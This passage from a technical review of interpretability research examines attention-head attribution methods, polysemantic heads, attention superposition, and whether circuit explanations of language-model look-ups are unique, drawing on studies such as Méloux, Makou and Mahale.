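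Measuring the weight instead of the score makes the circuits much smaller. On the indirect object task, circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small, down from 639 with an earlier version of the method, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. A language model then described each signal, and a judge tested the description on new pairs of tokens. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is low, because a description passes if the judge accepts it reliably more often for the signal's strongest examples than for random ones.

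Unlike a list of heads, the traces show which signals lead a head to attend to a particular token. In *Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to*, the answer is the second name. Four heads mark *Kelly* as the second item in a pair, and an S-inhibition head writes the same feature at *to*. The name mover head 9.9 attends to *Kelly* because the two match. When the answer is the first name, 9.9 receives a very different signal, which the descriptions link to more general cues about parallel structure. These findings agree with the earlier patching result that the S-inhibition heads send mainly information about position. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they choose the threshold by a rule of thumb and that their method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

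### Attribution through whole components and through weights

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that starts from a component's contribution to the output and passes credit backwards through each head's queries, keys and values until it reaches the tokens. It requires neither features nor singular directions. UNPACK measures an earlier component's influence on a head's attention by taking the standard deviation, across positions, of that component's contributions to the attention scores. A component that raises every score equally therefore has zero measured influence.

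On 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, the best version ranked the correct name as the most important token 97% of the time. Tracing attention only through the keys lowered this to 21%, or 58% when the start-of-text marker was ignored. An explanation that leaves out the query therefore misses much of the mechanism. The method also recovered three known connections in the circuit, including the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries.

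Chen and colleagues tested only this task, where they knew what to look for. MLP layers and early heads can get a lot of credit simply because many paths pass through them. Filtering by query, key or value brings out the expected connections, but a researcher wouldn't know which filter to use on an unfamiliar task. Because credit is assigned to whole components, the result shows which head influenced another head's attention but not what information it supplied.

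Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead of the activations. They split each weight matrix into many simple parts and train them so that any given input needs only a few, even when an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate. A score is then a sum over pairs of query parts *c* and key parts *c′*:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} z_c(x_i)\, \left(u_c^\top R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}\right) z_{c'}(x_j) .$$

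Here $z_c$ and $z_{c'}$ measure how strongly the input activates each part, $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the directions the parts write to, and $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The sum includes position explicitly, which Anthropic's QK attribution does not.

They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In its second attention layer, one query part and one key part were needed on nearly every token, and their interaction was strongest at short distances. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query part had no noticeable effect. The previous-token behaviour therefore comes from a pair of weight components that spans several heads.

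The same query part also interacts with a key part that responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks, which makes most of these heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. The clearest previous-token head in the model shows both behaviours and puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

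## Whether one attention head does one job

Researchers usually name a head after what it does on a chosen set of prompts. Name movers copy a name in sentences about Mary and John, and retrieval heads find a planted sentence in a long text. Naming heads this way assumes that they do the same thing on other text. But a head's weights can respond to many different things, and prompts about names show only what the head does with names.

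### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how a similar premise can fail for neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the final-layer vector for each. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in that vector, not a unit in an MLP layer. They read the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron they studied.

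Among Quora questions, neuron 221 had its highest values for those about the meaning of a song. In a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date, such as *On 15 September 1940*. In novels, its top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket. Each list alone would suggest a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing in common.

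Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions in the same space. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

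The patterns arise largely because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each supplies a different cluster. Some directions had a more general meaning. In 1.9% of the tested pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. But 23–30% of pairs showed such a trend in any single collection, so most of those trends did not generalise. The team recommends testing every interpretation on several data sets.

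Neo and colleagues suggest that their study of next-token neurons may avoid this illusion. They expect each neuron to behave consistently because it promotes one particular word, and they took their prompts from the varied text of The Pile.

The first reason applies to the neuron, but Neo and colleagues' explanations describe heads. Knowing that a neuron always promotes *number* doesn't tell us what else a head does when that neuron is inactive. The second reason is better, though mixing collections is a weaker test than checking each one separately. In 62% of the BERT comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten values did not overlap, so one collection would have taken all ten places in a combined list. Neo and colleagues' prompts were more mixed than that, but they acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one type of text.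 They also studied only each neuron's strongest prompts, and selecting top examples produced the illusion in BERT.

### Three behaviours in one early head

Luger and colleagues built the HeadVis tool to show what a head does across ordinary text. They used it on an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had previously studied for its role in measuring line width. At a line break, this head attends to the previous line break and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the length of the line.

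On ordinary text, the same head does two other things. Haiku's tokeniser splits the years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so *1776* becomes *1* and *776*, and the head attends from *776* to *1*. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from *ability* to *interpret*. These three behaviours account for most of the examples the team looked at.

The last two behaviours could both be described as one job, rejoining split tokens. To check whether the head handles them the same way, the team collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote the most. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues use such clusters to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because vectors can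 differ in ways that don't affect attention. But together with the token patterns, the clusters make them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours.

The team then varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, and the tokeniser splits 1987 to 1999 in the same way as the earlier years. Neither the attention patterns nor QK attribution on single examples had suggested a limit. A description such as "joins the two parts of a year" is right for 987 of the 1,000 years from 1000 to 1999, so a researcher who checked a few dozen random years could easily have missed the exception.

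### A label that was too narrow

Luger and colleagues also looked at the head that selected the correct option in the World War II question. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters, so the analysis that separated the line-width head's behaviours did not help here.

QK attribution was more useful. In the multiple-choice question, the head matches an "about to answer" feature with a "correct answer" feature. It matches features with similar roles in a sentiment-classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. The key marks some content as relevant, and the query represents being about to produce content of that kind. In every case, the OV circuit copies the content the head attends to. The team concludes that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying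 which item is about to come up.

This could still be many jobs with a similar form, because each example involves different features. The team passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in contexts other than multiple-choice questions. They were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, so the head's own weights bring them together. When the team did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

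Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they have checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. "Relevant content" could cover almost any token worth attending to, so a counterexample would be hard to find.

### A rule that works mainly on sentences written for it

The third head attends to things that don't belong, and it picked out the foreign city in 98% of the test sentences. Choosing at random among the five cities would be right 20% of the time.

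The team came to this rule through a puzzling example in ordinary text. The head attended from *Knicks* to *Kidd* but not from *Nets* to *Kidd*, although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. They then wrote sentences with one item that didn't fit. The head attended from *Madrid* to *Messi* but not to *Modrić*, who played for Real Madrid. It also attended from *Europe* to *Zambia*, the only non-European country in a list.

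When the team went back to ordinary text with the rule in mind, much of the head's behaviour did not fit it. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The team concludes that the rule describes only part of what the head does, even with places.

The 98% figure measures how often the head follows the rule when the rule applies, not how much of the head's strong attention the rule explains. One could measure that share by sampling cases of strong attention from ordinary text and counting how many fit the rule, but Luger and colleagues report no such count. Tests with hidden needles or with Mary and John have the same gap, because they also measure a head only in situations that call for the behaviour it is named after.

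### Several jobs in one head, or one job in several heads

The line-width head does several jobs. Several heads can also share a single job. Researchers use the term "attention superposition" for a layer that packs many jobs into fewer heads, so that each head carries pieces of several jobs.

In an MLP layer, a neuron with several jobs always involves superposition. A neuron writes $a\,w$, where the activation *a* varies but the direction *w* is fixed. If it responds to both Korean text and academic citations, it writes the same direction for both. Later layers can distinguish the two only if other neurons respond to one and not the other, so the information lies in a combination of neurons.

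As Luger and colleagues point out, a head doesn't have this restriction, because it can write in many directions. Suppose a head writes along $u_1$ when it joins the parts of a year and along $u_2$ when it finds a line break, where the two directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Its output is then

$$h = \alpha\,u_1 + \beta\,u_2, \qquad u_1 \cdot h = \alpha, \qquad u_2 \cdot h = \beta .$$

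A later component that reads $u_1$ gets the year information regardless of β, and needs no other head to interpret it. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Its jobs still share one set of attention weights, so they compete if both have a match from the same position.

Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head involves superposition. They suggest looking for weights for three new heads that each do one of its jobs, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original head's output.

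Ablation is harder to interpret when one head does several jobs or several heads share one. Removing a polysemantic head eliminates all of its jobs, so damage on one task doesn't show that the head is specific to that task. When several heads share a job, removing one of them eliminates only part of the job, so a small effect doesn't show that it is unimportant.

Polysemantic heads may be very common. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of all its heads, joined end to end just before the output matrix $W_O$. Each feature's direction therefore has one segment per head. With $d_k$ for the segment that belongs to head *k*, that head's share of the feature is

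$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_j \rVert} .$$

For each head, they examined the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They infer that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

They confirmed this for one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. They wrote prompts for two unrelated tasks: copying a digit, as in *Image 2/8 … Image 5/8*, and completing the string of characters at the end of a web link. They then ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

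The 90% estimate depends on what counts as a related set of features. The answer-selection head in Haiku would probably count as having several jobs, because its features look unrelated until one passes them through the head's weights. But ten features may not reveal every job a head does, so some of the 14 heads could be polysemantic too.

### Smaller units for an attention layer

If heads are poor units of analysis, one alternative is the features that Kissane and colleagues extracted from attention layers' outputs using autoencoders. They rated 30 features in each layer of GPT-2 small and judged 80% interpretable on average. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76–99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions.

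These features helped to solve a problem left over from the indirect object circuit, which was how its induction heads indicate the position of the first *John*. Three features in layer 5 that affected the answer seemed to respond to a repeated name according to whether it first appeared before or after *and*. Kissane and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second *John* with outputs from prompts that had different names, and filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. As long as the first occurrence stayed on the same side of *and*, the patched outputs kept 93% of their effect on the logit difference. They kept 43% when the prompts differed only in having *alongside* in place of *and*. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word *and*, not just on which name came first.

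Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but the features suggested that 5.1 needs a longer match than 5.5. In real text where at least two preceding tokens matched, 5.1 put an average of 0.55 of its attention on the token that induction predicts. When the team replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens, this fell to 0.05, while 5.5 still put 0.43 there.

An autoencoder of this kind works on what the heads have already written, so it can't explain why they attended where they did. It also doesn't assign a feature to a fixed set of heads, because the heads' contributions vary from prompt to prompt. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an earlier update from Anthropic, address the second problem with multi-token transcoders. Each feature gets its own attention pattern, which is a fixed mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads:

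$$\hat a^{\,n}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{nh}\, a^h_{ij} .$$

Here $a^h_{ij}$ is head *h*'s attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, and $c_{nh}$ is how much feature *n* relies on that head. If a feature belongs to a single head, only one of its coefficients $c_{nh}$ is nonzero.

To test whether jobs are spread over heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained others in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of its features linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition, though they describe all their results as preliminary.

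The comparison shows that one head per feature is too few, but the reason could be simpler than superposition. If two induction heads both copy the same token, a feature for that token needs both heads, even though each is easy to interpret alone. Similar duplication could also explain the team's evidence that features extend across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. But the team chose those layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the two layers may overlap more than most pairs.

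Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, while low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained about 6,000 small heads to reproduce the output of each 12-head layer in Pythia-160M, with 64 active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used about 32,000 for each 32-head layer, with 128 active at each token. Each small head has its own value weights and writes its output in a single direction.

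Some of these units are very specific. When Llama processes *36+62=*, three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

For each unit in Pythia, He and colleagues counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of the unit's output. About half the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. These figures come from the paper's appendix; in the main text, they reported that only about 25% of units were spread over several heads. One unit that predicts *you* by induction draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so this example is as consistent with simple overlap as with superposition.

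Lorsa's units are not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share the same query and key weights. The reconstruction got worse when those weights were made simpler than those of the original heads, which may mean that deciding where to attend requires several dimensions. Anthropic's *Aunt Mary Sue* example also suggests this, since its heads made at least two separate matches.

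| Method | What one unit is | Where its attention comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | One output direction | The model's heads, in proportions that vary by prompt |
| Multi-token transcoder | One output direction | A fixed mixture of the model's heads |
| Low-rank sparse attention | One output direction | Newly learned queries and keys, which a group of units shares |
| Parameter decomposition | One simple part of a weight matrix | Pairs of query and key parts, within the model's own heads |

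Luger and colleagues point out a drawback of the first three methods. Each unit writes in one direction, so the methods split a job that needs many directions into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different token, such as *board*. An ordinary induction head copies whatever token it attends to, so a single general rule may describe it better than hundreds of special cases.

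### Parts that span several heads

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, so it doesn't have to treat each attention head as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues divided the 24 weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 parts. The model used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 at each position. When the team allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use hardly changed, whereas larger transcoders split their features more finely.

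A part can span several heads because a layer's query matrix stacks the query weights of all its heads. Each part has the form $u\,v^\top$. It reads one direction *v* from the residual stream and writes a vector *u*, which has one section for each of the layer's six heads. In the layer the team studied most closely, no query or key part lay entirely within one head. This is only weak evidence that the heads share a job, because the method does not require a part that mainly uses one head to be zero in its sections for the others.

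Ablating the previous-token part provides stronger evidence, because it weakened the same behaviour in several heads at once. In a more selective example, a query part that responds to verbs such as *is* and *seems* interacts with a key part for the word *it*. This makes the verb attend back to *it*, mainly in one head and less strongly in another. The match is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence.

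These parts may not be the model's own units. When the team kept only the parts the method marked as important for each input, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. Ablating supposedly unimportant parts could also change the output drastically if an adversary had enough steps to choose them. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

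The method separates computations largely by finding inputs where one matters and another doesn't, but the previous-token part matters on 96.7% of tokens. If several heads each had their own previous-token mechanism, and all of them mattered on nearly every token, the method might combine them into one part. The team also found weak evidence that different heads carry different information from the tokens they attend to, so the heads may share a rule for where to attend but do partly different jobs.

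A month after this work appeared, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attention features are spread over several heads, but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two positions are compatible because Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting only behaviours that are hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several are viewed together. They exclude Haiku's line-breaking heads, which jointly do something complex, because each makes sense alone. The previous-token behaviour also does not meet this standard, because its clearest head is recognisable without the others.

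Bushnaq and colleagues don't call their finding superposition either. They reserve that term for a layer that spreads computations over a smaller number of heads. The layer they studied uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts in six heads, which suggests superposition, but a part may not be a complete computation.

Luger and colleagues' statement is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own earlier update, which reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". That evidence came from comparing how well whole sets of features reconstruct a layer. Such comparisons can support superposition without identifying a single case of it, and they also count a job as spread across heads when the heads overlap. So there is good evidence that some jobs involve several heads, but no one has yet worked out an example in a large model where the job can't be recognised in any one head alone.

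## Whether a look-up has only one correct explanation

If several heads share a job, or one can take over from another, researchers may be able to describe a look-up with more than one circuit, and each may pass the same tests. Identifiability concerns whether the tests leave only one acceptable explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data. For example, if the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, no amount of data can reveal either one.

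Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable, in their sense, if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. The case against identifiability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers accept an explanation of a behaviour if it passes certain tests. A common one is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.
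2. Several incompatible explanations pass those tests.
3. Therefore, passing the tests does not single out one explanation.

Two explanations are incompatible if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An account of a look-up in terms of pointers and one in terms of heads can both be true, because they simplify the model in different ways. The argument that a look-up can have several incompatible correct explanations is valid, so critics have to demand stricter tests or deny that the explanations that pass the existing tests conflict.

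### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a very small case. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B .$$

The output therefore always equals *X*. To test a circuit, one sets every component outside it to 0.

| | Normal output | Output when *X* = 0 and *A* is set to 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and *B* is set to 1 |
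|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| *A* alone | *X* | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | *X* | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits reproduce the normal output: *A* alone, *B* alone, and the two together. A preference for small circuits gives no reason to pick *A* over *B*, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. It also rules out the pair, which is the only complete description of the network.

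Intervening on single components makes the correct circuit identifiable again. If *X* is 0 and a researcher sets *A* to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only *B* still outputs 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only *A* in the same way. Only the circuit that contains both matches the network in every case. These interventions are a form of activation patching, since 1 is the value that *A* or *B* would have in a run where *X* is 1.

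Adding tests can only shorten the list of candidate explanations, as long as one candidate passes them all. Here we know which components to change, but in a large network, a second pathway may be active only on some inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would expose it. The backup heads in the indirect object circuit are an even harder case because they do little until someone removes the name mover heads.

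### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues searched for all the explanations of networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for each of the two input combinations whose XOR is 1.

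They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Of all possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they assigned logic gates to the neurons, layer by layer, wherever a gate's values were consistent with the neuron's activations. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a placement, they patched those neurons' values from one input into another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, 159 placements passed every test, including some for each algorithm. This kind of patching does identify the correct explanation in the two-pathway case, so its success can depend on the network.

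Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates brought no clear further reduction. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

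The circuit counts overstate the number of distinct explanations, since adding an idle connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. But choosing only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. A more serious limitation is that these networks have no attention heads and perform no look-ups. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

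### Many circuits for copying a token

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real look-up in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model then has to produce the target word, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do.

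The team kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They found the circuits with ACDC, a program that removes connections between heads and MLP layers if they barely affect the output. They ran it three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, and got 75 circuits. In all but the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band.

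To compare two circuits, the team divided the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also tested circuits from the two rarer bands on the two more common ones, and the reverse:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy, rare-word circuits on common words | Accuracy, common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
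| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Circuits from the same band had only slightly more in common than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two runs on the same band typically shared well under half their connections. Yet most circuits also worked on words from other bands. The main exception among the larger models is the 71.7% in the last row. The team attributes it to common-word circuits being smaller.

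Makou and colleagues tested whether connections that appeared in only one band did something special for that band by adding them to the connections that all five conditions shared. Depending on the model, this helped the other bands 81–97% as much as it helped the band the connections came from. That band's advantage was 1.6–2.9 percentage points. It fell to at most 1.2 points when the team replaced missing activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, although using zeros also made the circuits less accurate overall.

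The connections fit this result. Between 85% and 100% of the basic copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, appeared in every condition. The band-specific connections came disproportionately from heads that attend to the attention sink or spread their attention widely. In every model above 70M parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

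Finding no differences is informative only if the method could have detected them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. The comparison can still miss differences between token positions or between features inside one head, because it treats each connection as a single unit.

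### Circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. Their main case was the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They learned which connections to keep by minimising

$$\text{loss} = E + aN + bK + cR .$$

Here *E* is high if the circuit gives wrong answers, *N* grows with the number of connections, and *K* is high if the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit. *R* penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses, and *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts.

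Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time when everything else was set to zero. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections.

Another measurement suggests that GPT-2 does not have two independent ways to do the task. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model got only 46% of the names right, no better than guessing, even though it still had 93% of the second circuit's connections. The second circuit therefore does not take over when the first is missing. It may need the 96 connections the two circuits share, or other parts of the model may interfere with it.

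Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, which averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Chen and colleagues take the drop in shared connections as more circuits are compared as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, and the 11 connections alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

The team reduced these 11 to a circuit of three connections that was still 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. In this circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every position. It would then presumably lower the logit of *John*, which occurs twice, more than that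 of *Mary*, which occurs once. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the circuit gives the correct name without locating *Mary*, whereas the name movers in the intact model do locate it.

No single connection in this small circuit is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the team excluded all three connections from the search, they found no circuit above 80% for the whole task, but they did find good circuits when they searched separately on sentences with each order of names.

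Chen and colleagues found similarly low overlaps, from 5% to 11%, on eight other sets of prompts, most of them about grammar. They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. A logit is a sum of many contributions, and the right answer's logit only has to be higher than the others. With thousands of connections, a vast number of subsets can produce nearly the same sum. They prove that such circuits exist if the contributions add up approximately linearly, but the proof doesn't show that the model relies on each of them.

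### Alternative groups of neurons

The same reasoning helps explain results for MLP neurons. Yavuz changed answers such as *Paris* to *France* by patching groups of 12 neurons, and also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

Two subsets with no neuron in common could often each reverse the model's preference. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions on which the whole group reversed it in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

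Such subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons changes the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 5.5 logits, any six neurons can reverse the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of six. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The measured effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets were more common when the lead was small. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead under 4 logits and for 4 of 13 with a larger lead, though Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

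These questions test recall of facts stored in the weights, so applying the result to context look-ups is an extrapolation. But the threshold argument would apply to any look-up in which several heads add to the same logit.

### Whether a circuit describes every example

Researchers usually find one circuit for a whole set of prompts, but that circuit may not describe the individual prompts well. Li and Subramani measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using six tasks and five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and a multiple-choice task about colours, have answers that appear in the context. The others cover arithmetic, logic and science questions.

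For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit *S* consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. With $C_i$ for the components selected on example *i*, consistency is the average share of $C_i$ that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

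They also measured specificity, by comparing how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated another task's. With EAP-IG, a method that estimates patching effects from gradients, the results were:

| Unit | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

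Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific, and circuits made of neurons showed the opposite pattern. The indirect object task was an exception to the neuron result, because ablating its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. Preliminary tests with autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

Specificity is low partly because the units are large. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP layers, which many kinds of computation are likely to need. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the attention sink.

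The choice of method also had a large effect. EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching, produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by an average of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56.

Identifiability fails when several explanations fit the same inputs equally well. Explanations can also vary between examples without such a failure, because a model may use different mechanisms on different prompts, as when it relies on positional, lexical or reflexive pointers in different parts of a list. Each explanation is then correct for some of the inputs.

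### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues conclude that their copying circuits are different samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs that all carry out the same computation. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for one task, all of which are active when it runs normally.

Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that the circuits researchers find are not interchangeable. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (identifying indirect objects) fixed and varied the analysis. Using only options from published implementations, Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of six discovery methods with different kinds of ablation, faithfulness measures, size thresholds and prompts. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

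From each circuit, Mahale derived the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers dominate and how widely the behaviour is spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when size was held fixed and only the layers were compared.

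Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate one would expect from the two circuits' accuracies alone. Circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of this agreement was what chance would produce.

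This figure includes many poor circuits. A third of them had only ten connections, the smallest size, and circuits of that size were right about half the time. Circuits that answer at random will get the same prompts right only by chance. The stronger evidence is that kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached about 95%. This means that large circuits also failed on different prompts. But these failures could come from what each circuit leaves out, so they don't show that two circuits work differently on the prompts that both get right.

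The two sets of results are compatible because the studies were designed differently. Makou and colleagues used one method to find circuits, checked that the circuits performed well, and compared their average accuracy. Mahale changed the method, kept circuits that performed poorly, and compared results on individual prompts. For copying a repeated sequence, the evidence favours one mechanism with a variable set of supporting connections, particularly since Makou and colleagues also found that the circuits' internal representations were interchangeable between frequency bands.

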